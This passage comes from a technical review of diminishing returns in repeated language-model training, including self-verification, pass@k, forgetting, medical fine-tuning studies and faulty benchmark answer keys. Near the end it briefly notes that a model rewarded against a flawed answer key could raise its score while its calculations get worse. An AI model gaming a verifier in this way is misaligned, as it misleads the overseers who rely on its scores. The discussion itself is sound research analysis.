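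The simplest remedy is to discard useless groups and draw other questions until the batch is full, as a method called DAPO does. In the simulation, DAPO was the fastest way to learn the hardest questions, but it needed 3.5 times as many answers. Other methods try to reduce the number of extra answers. *GRESO*, for example, predicts which questions will be useless and skips them, according to *EP-GRPO* (2026). Leaving the useless questions in doesn't help. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes a training run on 190 problems that a small model had solved in either all or none of 512 attempts. These problems gave no reward signal, so the main influence on training was a penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point.

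Losing the questions the model always gets wrong matters more, since they contain what it still has to learn. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.86 between the share of such questions and a model's relative performance during training. The correlation can't show which causes which, because a weaker model fails more questions anyway.

Discarding these questions doesn't teach the model to answer them, so several teams use a stronger model as a teacher. In *Distill Where You Fail* (2026), the student model trains directly on the teacher's correct solutions to questions it failed every time. *Zone of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) compares five remedies on two small models. The two without a teacher performed about as well as the standard method. The two that trained on a teacher's solutions did better on image questions but worse on text and video. The paper's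 own method, which adds the teacher's help to the question, did best throughout.

Supervised fine-tuning has a related problem. Its training signal is an average over all examples, so it weakens as the model masters most of them, even if the model still fails at one particular kind of question. *Skill-Targeted Adaptive Training* (He, Panigrahi and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for addressing this, called STAT. A scoring model went through the answers that the student, the model being trained, gave to 1,000 questions from MATH, a set of competition problems, and picked out those that looked weak. GPT-4o-mini, the teacher, listed the skills missing from those answers. The researchers then chose training examples that practiced those skills. In a second version, the teacher wrote new examples.

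Ordinary fine-tuning raised Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's score on MATH from 44.0 to 44.8 percent. Choosing examples that taught skills the model lacked raised it to 51.5 percent. The teacher had also rewritten some solutions, but training on the rewritten solutions without the selection raised the score to only 45.2 percent, so the selection accounted for most of the gain. Choosing examples for their general similarity to the difficult questions raised it to 46.0 percent. The missing skills were often elementary, such as basic algebra.

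STAT's advantage was smaller for Qwen2.5-3B, and reinforcement learning reduced it further. That model scored 61.6 percent on MATH after reinforcement learning alone and 62.8 percent when STAT came first. The corresponding scores for the Llama model were 45.4 and 52.2 percent. The gain from targeted data therefore depends on the model and its other training.

### The model can no longer judge its own answers

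When a developer has no answer key, the model can judge its own answers and train on those it accepts. This works only if it judges answers better than it writes them. Song and colleagues call the difference the generation-verification gap. In its simplest form, the gap is the accuracy of the accepted answers minus the accuracy of all answers. If 60 percent of all answers are right and 75 percent of the accepted ones are, the gap is 15 percentage points. Apart from any gains from better formatting, training on the accepted answers should raise accuracy to about 75 percent at most.

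Accuracy would keep improving if the model judged its own answers equally well in every round. Suppose it always accepts 90 percent of its right answers and 45 percent of its wrong ones. Right answers are then twice as likely to pass, so each round doubles the ratio of right to wrong answers. Over three rounds, accuracy rises from 60 percent to 75, 86 and then 92 percent, and each round removes a slightly larger share of the remaining errors.

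Real models don't keep this up. Song and colleagues ran several rounds with models of 7 to 72 billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, about as quickly in the largest model as in the smallest. This is probably because training removes only the mistakes the model can recognize. When one model judged the answers of several others, it improved the stronger models' answers less, because their errors were harder to spot. Models also rate their own answers generously. On a scale from 1 to 10, every model gave itself 10 more often than any other score.

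The possible gain depends on the task. Checking a finished sudoku is much easier than solving one. A 72-billion-parameter model solved only 9 percent of small puzzles, but when it judged its own answers, the ones it chose were right 26 percent of the time. Smaller models judged too poorly to gain anything. On trivia questions, the gain was below one percentage point at every model size, even though the largest model answered 41 percent correctly. Song and colleagues suggest that a model that doesn't know a fact can't check it either.

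Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) studied this in more detail in *The Future of Facts* by teaching models 150 invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease. All the models learned to judge a fact before they could state it, and for most of them the gap between the two abilities closed as both approached their maximum. So a gap does exist for facts, but mainly for those that a model has seen too rarely to recall. A model that trains on its own answers gains little from this gap, because the model has to write the right answer before it can choose that answer. The gap would be more useful if the candidate answers came from elsewhere, such as a list of drug names.

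Combining several ways of judging can help a little. For the 72-billion-parameter model on school mathematics, the best single method produced a gap of 2.5 points, and accepting only answers that passed all three methods raised it to 3.7. Outside feedback helps more. The survey *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that without it, models struggle to correct themselves and sometimes make their answers worse. But even a perfect verifier doesn't prevent saturation. Zhong and colleagues used an answer key in their medical experiment, and most of the gain still came in the first round.

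### Answers lose variety, and the model memorizes repeated data

Training on accepted answers makes a model repeat what worked, which raises its accuracy but can also eliminate rarer solutions that later rounds need. Researchers measure this loss with pass@k, the share of questions for which at least one of $k$ answers is right. If the model answers a question correctly with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $k$ independent attempts is $1 - (1-p)^k$.

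Accuracy and pass@k can move in opposite directions. A model might get one question right 60 percent of the time and another 10 percent of the time. Its average accuracy is then 35 percent, and with 16 attempts at each question its pass@16 is about 91 percent. If training raises the first rate to 95 percent and lowers the second to zero, accuracy rises to 47.5 percent but pass@16 falls to 50 percent, and the next round has no right answers to the second question to train on.

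Song and colleagues saw this pattern in self-training, where pass@k rose over the rounds for small $k$ and fell for large $k$. *EvoLM* (Qi, Nie and colleagues, 2025) reports the same pattern in reinforcement learning. The researchers trained more than 100 small models from scratch, so they knew what each had already learned. In one series, a one-billion-parameter model was trained on the same 100,000 questions for up to 32 epochs. The accuracy of its single best answer peaked at around 8 to 16 epochs, but pass@16 fell sharply after four epochs.

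Repetition has a similar drawback in supervised fine-tuning. When Qi and colleagues repeated 100,000 worked examples, mathematics scores stopped rising at about eight epochs. Performance on other kinds of reasoning peaked at two to four epochs and then declined, which suggests that the model was memorizing solutions. When the researchers instead used new examples, up to 400,000 with one pass each, mathematics scores kept improving, but results on the other kinds of reasoning fluctuated and sometimes declined.

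Sampling more answers per question is one way to stop the model from losing rare solutions. A solution that the model finds 1 percent of the time is missing from 85 percent of groups of 16 answers, but from fewer than 1 percent of groups of 512. Training can make a missing solution even less likely, because it shifts probability towards the correct answers in the group and probabilities must add up to one. Liu and colleagues proved a version of this for a single training step in their work on BroRL, which samples 512 answers per question. In a simulation with 10,000 correct options among 128,000, small groups made some correct options less likely, while very large groups made all of them more likely.

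The tested model came from ProRL, a method that continues reinforcement learning for thousands of steps. ProRL periodically resets the reference point that holds the model near its earlier behavior, so the model can move further from that behavior. The model had still levelled off. Further training with 16 answers per question moved its programming score from 52.0 to 52.7 percent and left its score on reasoning puzzles almost unchanged. With 512 answers per question, its programming score reached 54.2 percent and its puzzle score rose from 61.3 to 63.1. The share of answers useful for training also increased, from 41 to 62 percent.

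Besides its larger group size, the BroRL run used about 65,000 answers in each training step, compared with 8,000 in the other run, and a higher learning rate to match. Larger steps based on more data may explain some of the improvement. On a few tests, neither run made consistent progress, possibly because even 512 attempts were too few for the hardest problems.

### New training undoes some of the old

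The net gain from a round is what the model learns minus what it forgets, so the gain can shrink if the model forgets more, even when it learns as much as before.

Average scores hide much of this, because a round that fixes ten answers and breaks ten others leaves the average unchanged. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, therefore compared individual answers before and after training in nearly 30 pairs of models. When base models went through supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, forgetting was low to moderate overall, and the models improved considerably in mathematics and logic. Further training of models that already followed instructions had little effect in either direction with little data, and mixed effects with a lot. The usual first round therefore looks fairly safe, but the effect of later rounds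 is harder to predict.

Which facts a developer adds also matters. Ye and colleagues tested their fine-tuned Llama-3-8B models on facts that the base model had known well. A model trained on 1,920 other facts that the base model knew well got 93 percent of them right, compared with 83 percent for one trained on 1,920 facts that the base model had never got right. A later round that concentrates on what the model still doesn't know could similarly make it less accurate on what it already knew.

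Some of what a model seems to forget is still there, so the forgetting may be partly reversible. When Davidson and colleagues trained their models on unrelated facts, the models' ability to state the invented facts they had learned earlier collapsed, but their ability to judge those facts declined more slowly and settled at a higher level. Ye and colleagues could undo up to 90 percent of the parameter changes from training without harm, and resetting parameters improved some of their models. The best amount to undo varied with the training data.

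Further fine-tuning can make an already specialized model worse. In *When Fine-Tuning Fails*, Pande, Kumar and Damle (2025) took a search model trained on about nine million examples from MS MARCO, a collection of web searches, and fine-tuned it on more data from the same collection in four ways. Its score, which depends on how high it ranks the first relevant passage, fell by 13.5 to 32.3 percent. None of the four runs used the model's original training objective, so either saturation or an unsuitable method could explain the drop.

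Earlier training can also reduce the gains from later training. In Qi and colleagues' experiments, reinforcement learning improved models less if they had already gone through many epochs of supervised fine-tuning. Developers who plan to use both may therefore get better results by stopping supervised fine-tuning early.

The usual remedy for forgetting is replay, which mixes some of the old data into the new. Qi and colleagues tested it during continued pretraining, an intermediate stage in which they trained the model on 50 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text. After fine-tuning, the model trained only on mathematics in that stage scored 19.3 percent on school problems. Replacing 8 billion of the tokens with the original general text raised the score to 21.0 percent, but replacing either 1.6 or 16 billion lowered it to about 16 percent. This erratic pattern suggests that chance played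 a part, so the gain at 8 billion is weak evidence for any general rule. A second remedy is to merge the old and new models by averaging their parameters, but Harmon and colleagues found that this didn't reliably reduce forgetting.

### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning can teach a model to solve problems that were previously out of reach or only makes it more reliable at things it could already do. The answer partly determines whether more reinforcement learning can keep producing gains, because if it only improves reliability, the base model sets the limit.

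Much of the evidence for a limit comes from pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. In Qi and colleagues' experiments, pass@16 fell once reinforcement learning went beyond about four epochs, while the model grew more consistent on the questions it could still solve. They concluded that training past the point of saturation mainly makes good answers more probable, and Yue and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2025. However, pass@16 rose in all five models that Qi and colleagues compared before and after reinforcement learning, in one case from 34.5 to 45.1 percent in mathematics. Du and colleagues tested a base model on 29 school mathematics problems that it had failed with its first choice of answer but solved after reinforcement learning. The base model was right in 23.5 percent of its random attempts, and it solved all 29 problems within 64 attempts.

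The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) cites a proof that methods of this kind can make no progress if the base model never produces a correct answer. Every group of attempts is then all wrong, so the model has no reward to learn from, however often it tries.

Those who think that reinforcement learning can add abilities point to longer runs and harder questions. ProRL reported that prolonged training let its model solve problems that the base model couldn't. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) starts with questions near the limit of what the base model can solve in many attempts. A teacher helps with a few questions that the model always fails, so that some attempts succeed, and reinforcement learning then strengthens what worked. Pass@256 improved more consistently than with ordinary reinforcement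 learning. But the teacher contributed something that the base model lacked, so the result doesn't show that reinforcement learning could have found it alone.

Pass@k is also an imperfect measure of ability. With four options per question, random guessing gives a pass@16 of 99 percent, so a high score on a multiple-choice medical exam would be almost no evidence of what the base model can do. Guessing matters less for the problems that Du and colleagues used, which require a numerical answer, but a model can still reach the right number through faulty reasoning.

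Greater reliability can also amount to a new ability on long tasks. A model that gets each of ten steps right half the time completes all ten about once in 1,000 attempts. At 95 percent per step, it succeeds about 60 percent of the time. Reinforcement learning may therefore make a long task feasible even if the base model could already do every step.

The two views therefore conflict less than they seem to. Short runs mostly make existing abilities more reliable. Longer runs and outside help can extend what a model does in practice, but the gains from longer runs come more slowly, and the gains from outside help depend on that help. Most of this evidence comes from models with a few billion parameters or fewer, and much larger models may produce a greater number of rare successes for reinforcement learning to build on.

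### What the remedies need

A developer can restore some gains with almost no outside input by undoing some parameter changes, combining several ways of judging, or stopping training earlier. Larger gains usually required a new input, such as a stronger teacher, different data, more computing power or a better base model.

A better base model raises the starting point, but it doesn't necessarily make fine-tuning add more. Qi and colleagues compared models with one and four billion parameters, each pretrained on 160 billion tokens. They tested the models on mathematics, grading the most common of 16 answers to each problem. After supervised fine-tuning, the smaller model scored 14.2 percent and the larger one 26.4 percent. Reinforcement learning raised these scores to 22.5 and 34.8 percent. Both models gained just over eight points, so the larger model's lead came almost entirely from the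 earlier stages.

Pretraining the larger model to get that lead also took about four times as much computing as pretraining the smaller one. When each was pretrained on only 80 billion tokens, the larger model had no lead, scoring 20.0 percent after reinforcement learning compared with 21.4 percent for the smaller one.

More computing power is easier to buy than a good teacher, but its returns diminish too. The BroRL run used 64 high-end chips for 174 hours, about 11,000 chip-hours, and raised the mathematics score by 1.3 points.

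Data can be scarce for other reasons. Replay needs the original training data, which the developers of many open models have never released. Someone also has to write new questions and answers for a specialist field and check that they are right. A stronger model can do much of this cheaply for a small one, as GPT-4o-mini did for STAT. The developer of the strongest model in a field has no stronger model to use, so it has to pay for specialists, experiments, more computing or a new base model.

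## What have repeated rounds of medical training achieved?

Most of the experiments so far involved mathematics, programming or general knowledge, but a few teams have published scores for each round of medical training. In most of their results, the second round added less than the first. The third round was less predictable, often adding more than the second and, in one experiment, as much as the first.

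### A model that writes its own medical questions

Zhong and colleagues trained their model on exam questions with an answer key. *MedZERO* (2026) describes a system that uses neither. The system alternates between training an Examiner model, which writes medical questions, and a Reasoner model, which answers them using web search and a database of medical facts. Each round has three steps.

1. The Examiner learns to write useful questions while the Reasoner stays unchanged. For each question, it also writes several possible answers and some related medical facts. The Reasoner answers several times without seeing the options, and a separate model matches each answer to an option. The Examiner earns the most when the answers partly agree. Near-total agreement suggests that the question is too easy, and very little agreement suggests that it is too hard or badly written. Further rewards favor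 varied questions and reasoning that the retrieved evidence supports.
2. The Examiner writes a new batch of questions, and the Reasoner answers each one nine times. The system keeps a question if 30 to 80 percent of the usable answers agree on one option, which means three to seven answers if all nine are usable. The facts that came with these questions go into the database.
3. The Reasoner trains on the kept questions with reinforcement learning. It earns a reward when its answer matches its own most common answer, and another when the retrieved evidence supports its reasoning.

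The main reward therefore measures whether answers agree, not whether they are correct. If three of four answers name pneumonia but the patient has a blood clot in the lung, training makes the wrong diagnosis more likely. Only the retrieved evidence can counteract this.

The paper gives scores on two tests after each round for a Reasoner that started from Qwen3-4B-Base, a four-billion-parameter model with no fine-tuning. One test is the health part of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question. The other is MedBullets, a set of expert-level medical questions, used here with four options each.

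| | Base model | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro health: score | 12.4% | 38.94% | 39.02% | 40.20% |
| Points gained | | 26.5 | 0.1 | 1.2 |
| Share of remaining error removed | | 30% | 0.1% | 1.9% |
| MedBullets: score | 19.8% | 35.20% | 37.30% | 41.90% |
| Points gained | | 15.4 | 2.1 | 4.6 |
| Share of remaining error removed | | 19% | 3.2% | 7.3% |

The first round produced about 95 percent of the total gain on MMLU-Pro and 70 percent on MedBullets. The third round added more than the second on both tests, so the gains didn't keep shrinking.

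These later differences are small compared with the noise. MMLU-Pro's health part has 818 questions, so the second round's gain of 0.08 points amounts to less than one question. MedBullets has only 308, so a score near 40 percent has a standard error of about 2.8 points. The round-three score on MedBullets may also be somewhat high. In the paper's other experiments, fully trained models of the same size scored between 38.7 and 39.1 percent, although their training questions may have differed. If 39 percent is more typical, the third round added less than two points, about as much as the second.

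### How much of the first jump was medical learning?

The first-round gain looks so large partly because the base model did so badly. On PubMedQA, a test about research abstracts with three possible answers per question, it scored 17.6 percent, when random guessing would score about 33 percent. On MedBullets, it scored 19.8 percent, when guessing would score 25 percent. The base model probably often failed to give an answer that the matching model could link to an option.

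The next larger model, Qwen3-8B-Base, did not have this problem. Before training with MedZERO, it scored 77.5 percent on PubMedQA and 57.8 percent on MMLU-Pro health. Doubling the number of parameters is unlikely to add enough medical knowledge to explain its lead over the smaller model. MedZERO training then raised its MMLU-Pro health score by only 3.4 points in total, compared with 27.8 for the smaller model. Most of the smaller model's gain on that test therefore probably came from learning to give usable answers.

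The matching model could also have been at fault for failing to recognize good answers, so the researchers matched the same answers again with a version trained to follow instructions. If that had been the problem, a better matcher should have raised the base model's average over five test scores, but the average fell from 15.48 to 14.49 percent.

Training without medical questions produced much of the same gain. Absolute Zero, a self-training method designed for tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics and coding, raised the small model's MMLU-Pro score from 12.4 to 32.4 percent. That is about three quarters of the gain from MedZERO's first round. On MedBullets, it achieved about 60 percent of the first-round gain. Some of this improvement may come from better general reasoning, so these shares don't exactly measure the effect of answer format.

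The comparison with the base model also combines the effects of training and access to information, because the base model answered from memory while the trained Reasoner could look things up. Giving the untrained model web search and the fact database raised its average across five scores from 15.48 to 22.20 percent. The trained model with these tools averaged 33.46 percent. The tools therefore account for more than a third of the total improvement in this average, and all the training combined accounts for the rest.

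Without the format and tool effects, the MMLU-Pro curve would look much less like rapid saturation. Medical learning may have added only a few points in the first round, in which case the decline to the later gain of 1.2 points is less steep than it appears.

Some of the later gains may not come from training the Reasoner either, because each round also adds facts to the database it searches. Results depended heavily on which facts the system kept. It averaged 33.46 percent with only the 2,599 facts that came with suitably difficult questions, 29.83 percent with all 5,014, and 26.48 percent with none. With 2,599 facts chosen at random, it averaged 22.71 percent, lower than with no facts at all.

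### Repairing mistakes and choosing what to practice

In *MedEvo*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer questions about medical images, drawing on 81,293 training questions with known answers. In each round, the model, called the student, tried every selected question eight times. Correct solutions could be added to the training data after a quality check, and failed ones became candidates for repair.

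GPT-5.6-sol, an OpenAI model, checks each of the student model's failed solutions for the first mistake that matters. It is given the images, the question and the student's reasoning, but not the correct answer. It then writes a short hint, such as a request to look again at one region of an X-ray without saying what is there. The student keeps its reasoning up to the mistake, adds the hint and writes the rest itself, with up to five attempts.

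A repair enters the training data only if its final answer matches the key and the new reasoning passes several checks. One check compares the probabilities that the student model assigns to the repair and to its original mistake. The repair must be somewhat less probable than the mistake, so that the student has something to learn, but not so improbable that the student can't learn it. In the first round, the team sent 27,233 questions for repair and succeeded with 19,567.

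The first round covers all the training questions. For later rounds, the team tests the latest student on 5,000 separate questions that never enter training, and sorts the results by type of image, part of the body, disease and difficulty. Each group $g$ gets a priority:

$$S_g = \epsilon_g + \alpha \rho_g.$$

Here $\epsilon_g$ is the share of the group's questions that the student gets wrong, and $\rho_g$ is the share that it answered correctly after the previous round but now gets wrong. The constant $\alpha$ sets how much this forgetting counts. After the first round, the student got 39 percent of ultrasound questions wrong and 18 percent of those about functional tests. If $\alpha$ were zero, ultrasound would get more than twice the priority of functional tests. Within each group, the team first repairs the kinds of mistakes the student makes most often, such as misreading an image or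 failing to compare similar diseases.

Each round then retrains the base model on the updated data, as in Zhong and colleagues' supervised arrangement. The training set stays at 81,293 questions, with one solution each. A new solution replaces an old one only if it wins a blinded comparison. Later rounds therefore improve the solutions without adding examples, so a power law in the number of examples would predict no further gain.

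The average score over seven tests nevertheless kept rising:

| Model | Base model | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Points gained each round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 65.57% | 67.22% | 67.42% | 69.12% | 1.65, 0.20, 1.70 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 67.91% | 69.73% | 70.81% | 73.04% | 1.82, 1.08, 2.23 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 71.83% | 74.71% | 74.95% | – | 2.88, 0.24 |

The smallest model seemed to have saturated after two rounds, but almost half of its total gain came after that. The team stopped training the largest model after two rounds, so nobody knows whether a third would have helped it too.

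The third round also produced at least as much improvement per question sent for repair as the first. The 9B model gained one point for every 16,500 such questions in the first round, 129,000 in the second and 14,000 in the third.

The 9B model gained 3.55 points in total, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 2.4 to 4.7. Wang and colleagues give no intervals for single rounds. If each round's gain is also uncertain by about 1.2 points either way, the third gain is probably real, but the second could easily be zero. The first and third gains are too close to tell which is larger.

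Chance in the training process probably doesn't explain the pattern. Across three training runs, the second round added 0.16 to 0.22 points and the third added 1.63 to 1.71. But all three runs used the same test questions, so repeating the training can't rule out that these questions happened to suit the third version.

The gains also varied widely between tests. On MedXpertQA-MM, an expert-level test, the 9B model gained 5.16 points in the first round, 0.23 in the second and 1.71 in the third. On OmniMedVQA, it lost 1.39 points in the first round and gained 3.83 in the third, which accounted for about a third of that round's average gain across the seven tests. On the medical part of MMMU, the model got slightly worse in the third round. On three of the seven tests, including OmniMedVQA, the second round helped the model more than the first.

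### What kept the later rounds productive

To test whether the choice of questions mattered, Wang and colleagues trained four versions from the same first-round model and data. The versions differed only in how they used the results from the 5,000 separate questions.

| Guidance for rounds 2 and 3 | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, repair only | 67.22% | 66.39% | 66.67% |
| Types of mistakes, but not medical categories | 67.22% | 67.32% | 67.53% |
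| Medical categories, but not types of mistakes | 67.22% | 67.01% | 66.21% |
| Both | 67.22% | 67.42% | 69.12% |

With repair alone, the model was slightly worse after two more rounds than after the first. With both kinds of guidance, it ended 2.45 points higher than with none. This is the most direct evidence in medicine that the choice of examples can determine whether a model seems to have saturated. How much each kind of guidance contributed is less certain, because using medical categories alone did worse than using no guidance, which is hard to explain except by chance or an interaction between the two kinds.

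The questions used to choose new training material also have to come from outside the training set. When the team chose material based on the student model's mistakes on its training questions, accuracy on those questions rose from 63.23 to 78.00 percent, but the average on the seven tests fell from 65.57 to 64.01. When the team used separate questions instead, training accuracy reached only 71.00 percent, but the test average rose to 69.12.

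Even the first round's gain depended on how the team made the repairs. When the student used a general hint instead of one specific to its mistake, the average after one round was 64.20 percent, below the base model's 65.57. Rewriting the whole solution gave 63.20 percent with a specific hint and 61.16 without a hint. Ordinary training on a stronger model's solutions reached 66.93 percent, still below the full repair method.

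A small, well-chosen set of questions can also produce much of the gain. The team trained one version on the 8,000 questions with the longest failed solutions and another on 8,000 random questions. Repair succeeded less often on the questions with long failed solutions, but the version trained on them scored 66.78 percent, compared with 64.35 percent for the random set. It achieved almost three quarters of the first round's usual gain with a tenth of the questions. Long failed solutions may simply come from harder questions, so length itself may not be what helped.

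Over three rounds, the method reduced the rate of image-reading mistakes on the separate questions by about 27 percent, but reduced mistakes from missing medical knowledge by only about 10 percent. This fits the earlier result that models gain little from their own attempts when they don't know a fact. A hint can prompt the student model to look at an image again, but the model may still not know what the finding means.

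Most of the help came from outside the model being trained. The method needs an answer key, a second model to examine failures and 5,000 extra questions to measure weaknesses. The second model's ability doesn't seem to strictly limit the trained model's, since the trained 35B and 397B models scored slightly higher than GPT-5.6-sol on the seven tests. The repairs were also imperfect. Two human reviewers checked a sample of the repairs and found that the images supported the reasoning in 78.5 percent of them.

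### A forecast of no growth after six rounds

In *AutoMedEval*, Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues (2025) repeatedly fine-tuned a 13-billion-parameter model to grade other models' answers to medical questions, using outside corrections in every round. The model grades its training cases, and GPT-4, with access to medical textbooks, suggests corrections to the gradings the model got wrong. A second copy of GPT-4 reviews each suggestion. If the two copies still disagree after three exchanges, a senior physician decides. The model then continues training on the corrected cases.

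The main score measures how often the model and a panel of doctors agree about the relative quality of three answers. It rose from 44.61 percent to 47.13 after one round and 48.65 after two, so the second gain was about 60 percent of the first. The researchers measured no further rounds. Instead, they fitted a curve to the three scores:

$$f(t) = \frac{0.5274}{\left(1 + e^{-0.453t - 2.83}\right)^3}.$$

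Here $t$ is the number of rounds, and the power of three appears because the model has to get all three answers right. Zhang and colleagues concluded from this curve that the score would reach about 52.2 percent after six rounds and then stop growing. The curve still rises by about 0.2 points in round seven and levels off toward 52.7 percent, so the gains become negligible after roughly six rounds.

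The larger problem is the one described earlier: three scores can't identify a ceiling. An exponential curve through the same scores levels off at about 51 percent. A third formula has no ceiling at all:

$$44.61 + 2.52 \log_2(t+1).$$

It comes within 0.05 points of every measured score, and by round 15 it predicts 54.7 percent, well above the published limit. The forecast of no growth after six rounds therefore comes mainly from the choice of formula. The measured scores support only the finding that the second round added less than the first, and with around 1,130 test questions, even that could be noise.

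### Narrower data and stored cases

In *FineMedLM-o1*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained Llama3.1-8B in three stages, first on 228,000 examples from all of medicine, then on 25,600 from internal medicine, and finally on 10,240 from endocrinology, the branch of internal medicine that treats hormonal disorders such as diabetes. They tested the model on private hospital data after each stage.

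| Test | Base model | After general medicine | After internal medicine | After endocrinology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal medicine | 40.77% | 55.01% | 60.55% | 62.50% |
| Points gained | | 14.24 | 5.54 | 1.95 |
| Endocrinology | 38.99% | 43.25% | 46.33% | 50.84% |
| Points gained | | 4.26 | 3.08 | 4.51 |

Gains from the same three stages shrank quickly on one test but did not clearly decline on the other, which covered endocrinology. On the endocrinology test, the last stage produced the largest gain with the fewest examples, and its gain per example was more than 20 times that of the first stage.

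These stages used different kinds of training, so the last gain doesn't show that repeating one kind would keep working. That gain may also have come more from concentrating on endocrinology examples at the end than from any new facts in them. The first stage used a random sample of about three quarters of the whole collection, which probably included most of those examples already.

Training on progressively narrower data also helped mostly within the narrow specialty. On the broader MedQA test, the base model scored 55.30 percent, a model trained only on general medical data scored 55.54 percent, and the model trained in all three stages scored 57.66 percent. Reversing the order of the stages lowered the score to 56.33 percent.

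A system can also gain medical experience without changing its parameters. In Chen, Li and colleagues' *MDTeamGPT* (2025), several copies of a language model play doctors from different specialties and discuss a patient until they agree. After each practice case, the system stores a summary if the answer was right, or an analysis of the error if it was wrong. For a new patient, it finds the five most similar stored cases and adds them to the doctors' instructions.

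Practice on 600 cases raised the accuracy of GPT-4-turbo, an older OpenAI model, from 84.3 to 90.1 percent on MedQA and from 77.6 to 83.9 percent on PubMedQA. Summaries of correct cases helped more than analyses of errors, and the two together helped most. When Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with six other models, accuracy levelled off after about 600 cases with all of them, and weaker models improved faster.

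This plateau concerns the library of cases, not the model's capacity to learn from further training. The doctors see only five cases at a time, so a larger library helps only if it contains closer matches for the new patient. Some of the stored experience was fairly general, though. Cases from PubMedQA raised the MedQA score by 3.6 points, compared with 5.8 for cases from MedQA. MedQA cases raised the PubMedQA score by 2.1 points, compared with 6.3 for cases from PubMedQA.

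### Shrinking gains at different speeds

Six of the score series above cover three rounds or stages of training: two tests each for MedZERO and FineMedLM-o1, and the average scores of two model sizes for MedEvo. The second gain was smaller than the first in all six, but the third gain was larger than the second in five. Some of the series come from the same models, so they aren't independent, but they don't fit a rule that every round adds less than the last.

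These six series also don't show that gains would have continued. Researchers are more likely to stop and publish after a good round than a bad one, so published series more often end with a strong round. None of them includes a fourth round, and the two older methods that Zhong and colleagues ran for five rounds ended in decline.

The stronger evidence comes from comparisons that start from the same model and vary what a later round adds. Starting from the same first-round model, Wang and colleagues found that untargeted repairs lowered performance, while targeted ones raised it by 1.90 points. How quickly medical gains shrink therefore depends heavily on whether the next round's examples address what the model still gets wrong, rather than being fixed by the model or by medicine. To find those examples, Wang and colleagues needed an answer key, a capable second model and a separate set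 of questions to reveal the weaknesses.

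## Is a medical plateau a limit of the model or of the test?

When Wang and colleagues chose better training examples, their models improved again on the same tests, so neither the tests nor the models had reached their limits. For the strongest models, the test is a more likely cause of a plateau, because their MedQA scores are close to perfect.

### The MedQA record since 2022

MedQA dates from 2020, and its usual English version has 1,273 test questions. In late 2022, Google researchers scored 67.6 percent with Flan-PaLM, the general-purpose model they adapted into a medical model called Med-PaLM. Since then, the record has alternated between models with medical fine-tuning and models without it.

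| Model | Year | Medical fine-tuning | MedQA score | Share of remaining error removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-PaLM | 2022 | No | 67.6% | – |
| Med-PaLM 2 | 2023 | Yes | 86.5% | 58% |
| GPT-4 with Medprompt, a prompting method | 2023 | No | 90.2% | 27% |
| Med-Gemini | 2024 | Yes | 91.1% | 9% |
| o1 | 2024 | No | 96.0% | 55% |

By the spring of 2024, the record score seemed to be levelling off. Each improvement removed a smaller share of the remaining errors, and if that pattern had continued, scores would have stayed below 92 percent. Then o1, a general model that reasons at length before it answers, removed more than half of the remaining errors. The apparent plateau had come from the models and methods of the time, not from the test.

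After o1's result, Stanford HAI wrote that MedQA might be approaching saturation. Some of the score may also come from memorization, since the questions had been public for four years and could have been in o1's pretraining data.

### How much faulty questions matter

At 96 percent, o1 missed about 51 questions, some of which may have no right answer. For *Medmarks* (2026), a practicing physician reviewed samples from four medical tests and found many questions that nobody could answer as written. One MedQA question depends on an electrocardiogram (a recording of the heart's electrical activity) that the test leaves out. The medical students who checked questions for *MedicalAgentsBench for Complex Medical Reasoning* (2025) found that another test's answer key gives the wrong cranial nerve for chewing.

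*Capabilities of Gemini Models in Medicine* (2024), which introduced Med-Gemini, estimated how common such faults are in MedQA. Clinicians first answered each question without the key and noted whether information was missing. They then saw the key and could disagree with it. They judged 7.4 percent of the questions unfit for testing, because 3.8 percent lacked information, 2.9 percent had a wrong key and 0.7 percent were ambiguous.

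Suppose a share $f$ of the questions is faulty, and a model still matches the key on a share $g$ of those. Even if it answers every sound question correctly, its score is

$$1 - f(1 - g).$$

A model that never matched a faulty key could score at most 92.6 percent. But o1 scored 96.0 percent, so it must have matched many of them. The text of a question with a missing figure may still contain enough clues to answer it, and a model may have memorized a wrong key.

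Med-Gemini's results give a rough estimate of $g$. Its accuracy rose only from 91.1 to 91.8 percent when the researchers removed the faulty questions, which implies that it had matched the answer key on about 82 percent of them. At that rate, the ceiling is about 98.7 percent, and faulty questions explain only 1.3 of the 4 points that o1 lost.

The 7.4 percent is uncertain, because clinicians often disagree with the answer key for other reasons. In *FindTheFlaws* (2025), clinicians assessed a GPT-4 model's answers to MedQA questions on which it did badly. One group agreed with the key on 45.6 percent of the early questions, and agreement rose to 57.6 percent after the researchers told the clinicians that the model did poorly on these questions. When clinicians disagreed with the key, the researchers couldn't tell whether the question was hard, the key was wrong, or British and American practice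 differed.

Faulty answer keys are a bigger problem in some other tests. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) describes an audit of MedCalc-Bench, a test of medical calculations. Five copies of an AI agent checked each answer, and at least four of the five found a likely error in 279 of 1,047 cases (26.6 percent). If a developer uses similar answers to verify a model's output in reinforcement learning, the model earns rewards for repeating the errors, and its score could rise while its calculations get worse.

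### Newer tests left more room

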